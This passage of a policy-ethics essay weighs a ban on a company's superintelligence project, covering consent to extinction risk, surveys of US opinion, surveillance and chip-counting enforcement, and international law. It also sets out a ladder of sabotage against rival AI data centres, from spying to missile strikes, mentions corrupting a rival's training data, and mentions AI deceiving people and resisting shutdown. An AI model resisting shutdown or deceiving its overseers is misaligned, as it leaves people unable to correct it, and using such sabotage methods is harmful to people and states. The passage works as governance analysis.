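Lawmakers must also choose what happens to the ban if nobody later decides whether to keep it. Under an expiry clause, the ban lapses unless the legislature renews it, so a deadlock in Congress would let the company start building regardless of the evidence. Under a review clause, the ban continues until somebody repeals it, so the same deadlock would keep patients waiting even after the danger had passed. Since people could later make up for some of the delay but not for extinction, the ban should probably stay in force during a dispute. The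 company could be allowed to sue if the government missed a review date or failed to examine the alternatives in a review.

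## Who may accept the risk for everyone, including people not yet born

Whichever limit a legislature chooses, somebody decides how large a risk of extinction is acceptable for everyone else. Häggström objected to Bostrom's surgery comparison because a patient who agrees to risky surgery accepts the risk only for herself, while the company would be operating on about 8 billion people without asking them. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, calls such risks societal, in contrast to individual risks such as eating too much saturated fat. Societal risks are more controversial because people have less choice about them.

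Even if every person with cancer or dementia agreed to the project, they would waive only their own claims against the company. The company would still have to justify endangering everyone else. Suppose the project has a 1% chance of killing everyone and a 99% chance of curing both diseases. These figures are hypothetical, because nobody knows the real ones. Sven Ove Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004) points out that people hardly ever know probabilities exactly, outside textbook cases about fair dice and coins.

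### A right not to be put at risk

Everyone has a right that the company not kill them. A right that the company do nothing to raise anyone's chance of dying would be too broad, because if people had that right against each other, nobody could drive through a town without every resident's permission. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an act must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them, and found no convincing threshold. People normally think that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, so it is hard to explain why a tiny risk of death does not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, Hansson concludes that a right against all risk would make social life impossible. Requiring everyone's actual consent would do the same, because each resident could veto every driver.

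The lack of an exact threshold does not help the company's case much. Traffic kills about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, or roughly 1 person in 7,000. A 1% risk of death is about 70 times the risk that all the world's drivers together create in a year. Nozick also thought some risky acts were permissible if the people responsible compensated their victims, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

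Hansson proposes that each person has a right not to be put at risk by others, who may override it only if the risk is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. On this view, one resident may endanger another by driving because the other may drive too. People can also exchange different kinds of risk and benefit, so someone who never drives may still gain from ambulances and deliveries.

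The company cannot offer others the right to impose the same 1% risk of extinction in return, because 100 such projects would carry a combined risk of 63%. It would have to offer the cures instead. People in poor countries would bear the same risk as the company's shareholders, so for the exchange to be fair, they would need a guarantee before the launch that they would get the medicines too. Even then, a healthy young person would gain little if safer research would have found the cures by the time she needed them.

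### What each person could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is another way to test the project. On this theory, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time and does not add them up, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's complaint depends on what they could expect before anyone knew the outcome (the *ex ante* version) or on what actually happens to them (the *ex post* version). Johann Frick, who defends the *ex ante* version, imagines a virus that threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a limp. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Beforehand, the second vaccine looks better for every child. But about 1,000 children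 would then die, and each of them would have a stronger complaint than a child with a limp.

One comparison for the company's project is between a healthy 20-year-old with 60 years left and a dementia patient who would gain 10 years from a cure.

| How complaints count | The 20-year-old's complaint if the project goes ahead | The patient's complaint if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| *Ex ante* | 1% × 60 = 0.6 years | 99% × 10 = 9.9 years |
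| *Ex post*, at full weight | 60 years | 10 years |
| *Ex post*, discounted by the chance that anyone has the complaint | 0.6 years | 9.9 years |

The *ex ante* version favours the project, because the patient expects to lose more from a ban than the 20-year-old expects to lose from the risk. Implausibly, it would favour the project even if only one patient in the world stood to gain, because the number of people at risk doesn't affect the comparison.

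Counting the 20-year-old's complaint at full weight favours a ban, but it brings back Nozick's problem: it would also forbid any car journey, since each might kill someone. *Ex post* contractualists can avoid this by multiplying a complaint's weight by the chance that anyone will have it. In the vaccine example some children will almost certainly die, so their complaint keeps its full weight. With extinction, either everybody dies or nobody does, so the complaint loses 99% of its weight and the project is allowed again. On this version, a policy certain to kill 80 million scattered people is worse than a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion, although the expected number of deaths is the same and only the second could end humanity.

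Contractualism gives a poor account of extinction if lost years are the only complaints. Scanlon's test also allows other complaints, most obviously that nobody authorised the company to gamble with other people's lives. Frick usefully adds that a risky policy must be justifiable to each person at every stage, not only at the start. This rules out a lottery that sends a few people to fatal medical experiments, even if it improves everyone's prospects before the draw, because nobody could justify the experiments to the losers once their names were known. The company would likewise lose any justification based on a 1% risk as soon as tests suggested that the risk was higher.

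Theorists also disagree about what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society, so this thought experiment does not settle the matter. Rawls expected them to follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which favours a ban. The economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise expected value, which could favour allowing the technology. Hansson doubts that the thought experiment gives us any new tools for judging real risks.

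### What makes extinction bad

The benefit needed to justify a 1% risk of extinction depends partly on what makes extinction bad. The philosopher Émile Torres sorts views on this question into equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist views.

On an equivalence view, which Torres largely shares, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths of the people who go through it. A 1% risk of extinction then means an expected 80 million deaths. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so the project would save more lives than it took, on average, if it produced a complete cure more than about eight years before safer research did. It would have to be even earlier if we counted years of life, because cancer patients are older than most people.

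Further-loss views also count what would be missing after extinction, such as future lives, art, and unfinished scientific work. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated in 1983 that 500 trillion people could still live if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 5 trillion lives, equal to 500,000 years of cancer deaths. No realistic head start on a cure could make up for that. However, some people who hold such views would count intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, and might not regard being replaced by them as extinction.

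Pro-extinctionists think a world without people would be better because it would contain less suffering or less damage to nature. Most still oppose killing and would prefer people to stop having children voluntarily, so they too would have reason to object to the project.

Extinction could also be a terrible loss without wronging the people who never come to exist. The contractualist philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that preventing their existence does not wrong them, since they will never have a point of view from which to reject anything. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2024) reports her conclusion that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause. Frick agrees that we have no duty to create people for their own sake, but thinks humanity has a value of its own. On his view, we have reason to ensure that humanity survives, but not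 to create as many future lives as possible. A government that accepted this could refuse the risk without claiming to speak for trillions of possible people.

Some people not yet born have a much stronger claim. About 130 million babies are born each year. If the system killed everyone 20 years after its launch, roughly 2.5 billion of its victims would have been born after the company made its decision. Finneron-Burns's argument does not exclude them, because they would have been alive when the system killed them.

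The philosopher Derek Parfit's "non-identity problem" complicates this claim slightly. Superintelligence would change how people live and whom they meet, so many of these victims would exist only because of the project and could not claim they would have been better off without it. But a parent who kills their child still wrongs the child, even though the child would not exist without the parent.

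### Whether a parliament can consent

Parliaments accept risks on behalf of people who object whenever they allow a nuclear power station or raise a speed limit. The objectors had a vote, courts protect their basic rights, and they can try to reverse the decision after the next election. Extinction would make that reversal impossible. Many constitutions already require more than a simple majority for fundamental changes, and a parliament that wanted to accept a 1% risk of extinction should need at least an explicit law and a very large majority. AI companies have no such permission from the public and are building more capable systems because nobody has forbidden it.

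No parliament can consent for other countries. The US Congress represents about 4% of the world's population, and people in Kenya did not elect it, whatever legal duties it may owe them. A treaty would have more authority, although some of the governments that signed it would not represent their own citizens. If every country had to agree, each would have a veto. Unlike a veto over driving, which would paralyse ordinary life, a veto over one exceptional project would leave most people living much as they do now, though it would harm patients waiting for the project's cures.

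Refusing the risk requires less authority than accepting it. A parliament that forbids the project is regulating a company within the parliament's own territory, which parliaments routinely do. Patients abroad may lose cures as a result, but their claim to the results of the company's research is much weaker than people's claim not to be killed by it.

A parliament can act for later generations only as a trustee. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions but cannot veto them. A trustee who manages a child's money may accept some losses, because the child will still own the rest. Staking the whole fund on one bet would normally breach the trustee's duty, even at good odds. Later generations would benefit from cures the technology produced, but most of them would still benefit if those cures came a few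 decades later.

### Whose values define the risk

Cremer and Kemp doubt that experts on existential risk should decide these matters for everyone else. They think a "Techno-Utopian Approach" dominates the field. It combines transhumanism (the hope of enhancing people into something beyond human), total utilitarianism (the aim of creating as much well-being as possible) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future can matter most). On this approach, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

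Few people seem to share this combination of beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family to which utilitarianism belongs. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. These figures are a good reason not to build the approach into public policy unnoticed, though they do not show that it is wrong. For example, people who think humanity must reach technological maturity will see a halt to AI as a danger in itself, so they may recommend safety research without seriously considering a moratorium.

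Cremer and Kemp want deliberative assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies on these risks. They argue that diverse groups solve problems better than groups of similar experts, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate risks that could kill them. The first argument works best for questions with a right answer, but how much risk to accept for a cure is partly a question of values. The second seems stronger, although voters may underestimate a danger they have never experienced.

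Their criticism applies less to extinction than to the wider idea of existential risk, since they accept that most people would want to avoid extinction. It also applies to supporters of a ban, who are no more representative than the company's engineers. It is probably best for experts to estimate the danger and state their assumptions, and for citizens or their representatives to decide whether the danger is acceptable.

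### What Americans say in surveys

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults thought so in February, while 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% wanted it to be faster. The share had hardly changed by the autumn, when 64% said "too fast" in an AP-NORC poll, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten voters chose careful development when a Fox News poll made them choose between that and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

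These questions were about AI in general. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, asked specifically about "superhuman" AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) offered voters several pairs of policies. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that Data for Progress polled people on Sanders and Casar's plan before the two introduced their bill. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later survey by Bryson Gillette.

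| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 30% never; 34% only once it is confirmed safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
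| Same poll | Same | The same ban, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | Same | Must companies show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
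| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos, September 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Should companies build AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% oppose |

The answers depend heavily on the alternative offered. Only 21% chose a ban over safety standards, but 63% chose the same ban over no regulation. The word "ban" may matter too, because 82% agreed that companies should have to prove they can control smarter-than-human AI before building it. Nobody can yet prove this, so for now the requirement would work much like the ban that most of the same voters had not chosen over safety standards.

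The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a "clear disconnect" between the leading companies' mission and the public's wishes. The 2025 poll supports this, although the questionnaire may have increased people's concern by stating that AI could advance from expert to superhuman level within months or weeks. It also described the possible benefits. In the poll, 58% called ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to build it.

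Among people who scored high on a test of their knowledge of what AI can already do, 79% considered extinction a good reason not to build, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But the test covered AI's ability to deceive people and to resist being shut down, so a high score partly measured awareness of the dangers.

People can oppose superintelligence without opposing all AI. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of the benefits. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

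People who answer a survey give an opinion about a policy, which is different from giving or refusing consent as a patient does before surgery. A patient hears about her own operation, can ask questions and can change her mind. Respondents who favour the policy cannot waive the rights of those who oppose it. The samples also leave out children and everyone outside the United States.

Polls are useful evidence against a claim that the public has silently accepted the risk. Nearly two-thirds of American adults wanted superhuman AI never built or built only once it was safe, and a company that made this claim would have to explain why. But even if a later poll showed 80% support, that would not be permission to endanger the other 20%, let alone the rest of the world.

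The polls in the table did not ask people what chance of extinction they would accept for a cure for cancer, or how long they would wait for a safer one. A government could learn more by putting those questions to a citizens' assembly, which could spend several weeks on them, hear from patients as well as safety researchers, and explain its answer to parliament. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "strong public buy-in" before a prohibition is lifted, and an assembly followed by a vote would be better evidence of that than a survey.

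## What harm the intervention itself could do

A ban would impose risks on people who never agreed to them. Its inspectors would need powers that a later government could abuse, and an attempt to stop a project in another country could start a war. These harms weaken the option-value argument for waiting, which assumes that a government can undo a mistaken ban.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

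In 2019 Bostrom described how an invention could leave governments with a choice between drastic powers and disaster. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, countries cannot reliably solve shared problems, and people have many different motives. He counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation, so the hypothesis covers disasters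 much smaller than extinction.

In one of Bostrom's examples, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be 8,000 such people in the world. Governments could not confiscate all the glass and batteries, and threats of punishment would not deter people who were willing to die. The police would have to catch them while they were still preparing, which would mean watching everyone. Bostrom imagines a "freedom tag" that each person wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's output.

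Bostrom does not recommend building a mass surveillance system. He writes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for such powers, and that the reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, roughly in proportion. He leaves open whether the dangers of those powers outweigh that reason. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, quotes him as saying that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

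The case for watching everyone applies only to technology that individuals can use, and for now only a few companies could attempt superintelligence. Bostrom separately discusses the danger that a few powerful states will have reasons to do something destructive. He doubts that domestic surveillance would help much with that danger, because reducing it requires effective cooperation between governments. A company's attempt to build superintelligence resembles the danger from states more than it resembles a homemade bomb.

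### Emergency powers and lasting tyranny

The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a state strong enough to prevent every dangerous invention would itself be a catastrophic risk. Such a state would have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent and to suppress harmless technologies that might strengthen its opponents. It would also need advanced AI to process surveillance recordings and might keep nuclear weapons to prevent rebellion, so it would be developing technologies it was supposed to restrain.

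A reader pointed out in a comment that the essay misreads Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that every state would have to monitor its citizens continuously, but only about the case of a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions. The objection about the state's incentives does not depend on that misreading.

Past dictatorships have ended through revolts, defeats in war or the deaths of their leaders. A world government with automated surveillance might survive all of these. Suppose a worldwide ban lowered the risk of extinction from 5% to 1% but created a 2% risk of lasting tyranny. The ban would still be the better choice unless such a tyranny was more than twice as bad as extinction. Some people would say it was, if the tyranny was cruel enough and could never end.

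Less dramatic abuse is more likely. In October 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress made it easier for the FBI to demand business records in terrorism investigations. From 2006 the government secretly relied on this law to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. A leak revealed the programme to the public in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised it, and Congress ended the bulk collection as the law was about to expire. The expiry date helped, but only after legislators and voters had learned what they were renewing. Inspectors who enforced a ban on superintelligence would also handle secret evidence, so judges and legislators would need access to it from the start.

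### Counting chips instead of watching people

Supporters of a ban reply that they want to monitor machines rather than people. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They point out that few companies can make the chips and that large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Governments could track shipments, keep inventories and require chips to report their location.

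The reply is convincing as long as dangerous systems need large data centres. MIRI's draft treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 processors unmonitored. In a year at typical efficiency, such a cluster could perform roughly 2 × 10^23 operations, about 1/500 of a training run of 10^26 operations. If training methods keep improving, a cluster of that size will eventually be able to train a system as capable as one that now takes 10^26 operations.

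| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until 16 H100s could match a run of 10^26 operations today |
|---|---|
| Sixfold, the recent estimate by Ho and colleagues | 3.5 years |
| Threefold | 5.7 years |
| 1.5-fold | 15 years |

These figures are rough. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs, and nobody knows how much computing superintelligence would need. Still, if improvements continue at the recent rate, states might be able to rely on counting chips, rather than watching people, for years but probably not for decades.

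After that, a government would have two ways to keep the ban effective. It could lower the limit until inspectors were checking ordinary offices and eventually homes, or it could slow the gains in efficiency by restricting research, as MIRI's draft would. The second would mean monitoring what computer scientists study and publish. This is far from universal surveillance, because they are a small part of the population, but it restricts freedom of thought much more seriously than an inventory of chips does. A ban that relies on counting chips therefore has to be a temporary measure that gives people time to develop something else, such as a proven method of keeping AI under control.

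### Deaths after the nuclear shutdowns

Economists have measured the harm from precaution in two countries that closed nuclear power stations after the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011. Germany shut down about half of its nuclear capacity that year. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly power-plant data to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, then compared the predictions with what happened between 2010 and 2019.

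Coal-fired plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The researchers put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because air pollution from burning fossil fuels shortened people's lives. Their 2019 working paper had estimated a higher cost of about $12 billion a year, along with about 1,100 additional deaths a year. Since the cost estimate has since fallen, the true number of deaths is probably lower too, but still substantial.

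Jarvis and colleagues conclude that officials would have to greatly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. If an accident cost €200 billion, for example, the policy would pay for itself only if it prevented one every 25 to 67 years. Germany had run reactors for about 50 years without any such accident. Deschenes reports in *Out of phase* that 81% of Germans nonetheless supported the policy in 2015, and suggests that people notice the danger of a meltdown more easily than deaths from air pollution, which nobody can trace to a particular power station.

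Japan stopped all its reactors and burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices, most of all in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. In the working paper *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use and how many more died in very cold weather as a result. They attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices in 21 cities, which have 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was similar, the total was about 4,600. They compare these deaths with an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation.

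That comparison shows how much harm the shutdown did, but not whether it was a mistake. Closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. Its benefit is the number of deaths it prevented from future accidents, which is harder to estimate. The evacuation was also a precaution, so most of the deaths that Neidell and colleagues attribute to the accident came from the response to it, though without an evacuation the radiation might have killed more people.

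The balance of harms and benefits in these studies does not apply to extinction, because even the worst nuclear accident would leave nearly everyone alive. If a ban on superintelligence caused 1,100 deaths a year, it would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused by lowering the annual risk of extinction by about 1 in 7 million, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. A real ban might cause many more deaths than that by delaying medical advances, and it might not lower the risk at all.

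A ban on the company's project could cause harm in the same way as Germany's nuclear phase-out. German officials closed nuclear plants to remove one danger, and power companies replaced the lost electricity with coal. Before banning the project, a government should ask what would replace it. If careful companies obey the ban and reckless ones move abroad, the most dangerous work may continue with fewer precautions. The German case also suggests that a harmful ban could stay popular for years, since the patients the project could have saved would be as hard to identify as the victims of polluted air.

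### The legal routes to action abroad

If the company moves to a country that welcomes it, its former government can negotiate, block chip sales to that country or restrict other trade. Anything more coercive needs a legal justification. The United Nations Charter forbids countries from threatening or using force against each other, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The Council could treat a superintelligence project as a threat to peace, but the United States and China could each veto action against their own companies.

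The main text on measures short of force is the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law. They recognise that a country may take otherwise unlawful steps, such as suspending a trade agreement, to make another country stop breaking international law. These steps, called countermeasures, must be proportionate, must not involve force, and must be reversible as far as possible.

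A country may take countermeasures only against one that has already broken an obligation, and no treaty forbids building superintelligence. Lawyers could appeal to the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other countries, but under the Articles, a duty to prevent an event is breached only when the event occurs, which for extinction would be too late. They would have to argue that the other government had failed to take reasonable care, for instance by letting the company work without any inspections, because a government can breach that duty before anyone is hurt.

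A government can plead necessity even if the other country has done nothing wrong. It may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and if it does not seriously harm the essential interests of another country or the international community. In 1967, for example, the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall. The British air force bombed it to burn the oil before more reached the coast, and nobody protested.

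Extinction would be grave, but showing that it is imminent is much harder. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity for abandoning a dam project on the Danube that it feared would damage the environment. The court held that a peril must be more than a possibility. It added that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable, but few experts would say that about extinction through AI. Under the court's reading, a state pleading necessity needs something close to proof, which the precautionary principle does not require.

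The plea of necessity also fails if the government helped to create the danger. A country with its own superintelligence project would struggle to claim that it had no part in a race. Necessity does not excuse a breach of a peremptory norm either, and lawyers generally accept the prohibition of aggression as one.

That leaves self-defence, which requires an armed attack or, on a wider view, an imminent one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor near Baghdad in 1981, it claimed self-defence against a future nuclear bomb, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, who teach law in the United States, conclude in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack, and they think it would seldom justify countermeasures.

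Corn and Jensen conclude that international law may allow some covert sabotage. No rule prohibits sabotage through computer networks as such. Corrupting the data that a rival uses to train its AI would probably not amount to force, and might not count as unlawful intervention either, unless the aim was to dictate the other government's choices. That condition is a problem for anyone who wants to stop superintelligence, because they would be trying to force another government to give up a project.

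### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage each other's superintelligence projects whether or not the law permits it. A state has reason to stop a rival's project because the rival would endanger everyone if it lost control of its superintelligence and could dominate everyone else if it kept control. If every government knows this, none will invest in a project that others are sure to sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

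They describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Hackers or bribed employees secretly spoil the training.
3. Open cyberattacks disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles destroy the data centre.
5. The conflict spreads to other targets.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is credible because data centres are hard to protect. Existing defences cannot stop hypersonic missiles, and building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also strike during construction. To keep the resulting stalemate stable, the paper recommends that governments agree in advance which actions count as which step of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks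 a harmless one. The stalemate is meant to last only until states have better ways of verifying what others are doing.

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, such as hacking. They think states will break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. MIRI's draft treaty, which does include such a threat, would cut non-members off from advanced chips and let members take "protective actions" against any country, inside or outside the treaty, on credible evidence that it was building superintelligence. Except in emergencies, members would first impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the facilities or attack them militarily, but only as far as needed to stop the project.

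Members could arguably consent to such measures against themselves when they join. A country that stayed out would not have consented, and a treaty cannot take away its protection under the UN Charter. The draft relies on self-defence against such a country, so it faces the same objections as Israel's attack in 1981. MAIM has a similar problem, because the Charter prohibits threatening unlawful force as well as using it.

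Both plans could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation, and that the danger grows as defences improve. If hackers and spies could no longer disrupt AI projects, a government would have to choose between bombing another country and doing nothing. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that countries might by default threaten to sabotage each other's projects, but that this arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is building and can disrupt it. A country that misjudged either could attack a harmless data centre or miss a dangerous one.

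On 1 March 2026, during a war in the Middle East, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. According to a legal analysis on the website Just Security, Iran's bombardment of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which included the data centres, undeniably began an international armed conflict with both countries. The attacks had nothing to do with superintelligence, but they confirm that data centres are easy targets and that a government which bombs one on foreign soil should expect the other country to regard itself as at war.

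Sabotage may not delay a country for long. Iran replaced the centrifuges that it lost to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli computer worm that damaged its uranium enrichment plant. If AI training becomes six times as efficient every year, a country that lost nine-tenths of its chips could make up for the loss in about 15 months without buying any new ones. It might need longer, because researchers also need chips to find more efficient methods. But it would have a new reason to hurry and to hide its work. After Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme.

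### Which mistakes people could undo

A ban on training superintelligence, enforced by inspecting data centres, would be fairly easy to reverse. If the ban proved to be a mistake, Parliament could repeal it and companies could resume their work. Humanity could recover from the delay, but some patients whom the technology might have saved would have died in the meantime.

A restricted industry can recover more easily if officials keep its equipment. Japan kept many of its reactors and has restarted more than a dozen, while Germany closed its last three in 2023 and has been demolishing its nuclear plants. A government unsure about AI could store chips under seal instead of destroying them, and pay researchers to keep working on safety so they don't lose their skills.

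Lifting a ban risks a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If training methods improved sixfold a year during a three-year ban, companies could afterwards get 216 times as much from the same chips. Progress that would have taken three years might then arrive in months, with less chance to notice problems along the way. Restricting research would shrink this jump, and so would lifting the ban gradually by raising a limit on computing.

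Surveillance is reversible only while courts, elections and a free press still work. A government that has used its inspectors against the opposition may not allow a vote that would remove those inspectors. Powers over chips are safer than powers over people, since a list of data centres is of little use for finding dissidents. International control could be harder to undo than national control if a single institute held the only advanced AI, because outside powers might be unable to challenge it.

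Some sabotage does little lasting damage, since a company can repeat a spoiled training run, but an attack that starts a nuclear war does irreversible harm. Suppose bombing a rival's data centre carried a 10% chance of a war that killed 5 billion people. The expected toll would be 500 million deaths, so the attack would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 6 percentage points to save lives on balance, again counting only people now alive. People who also count future generations would accept a smaller reduction. But an attack that merely delayed the project by 15 months would achieve even that smaller reduction only if somebody used the time to make superintelligence much safer or to negotiate a lasting halt.
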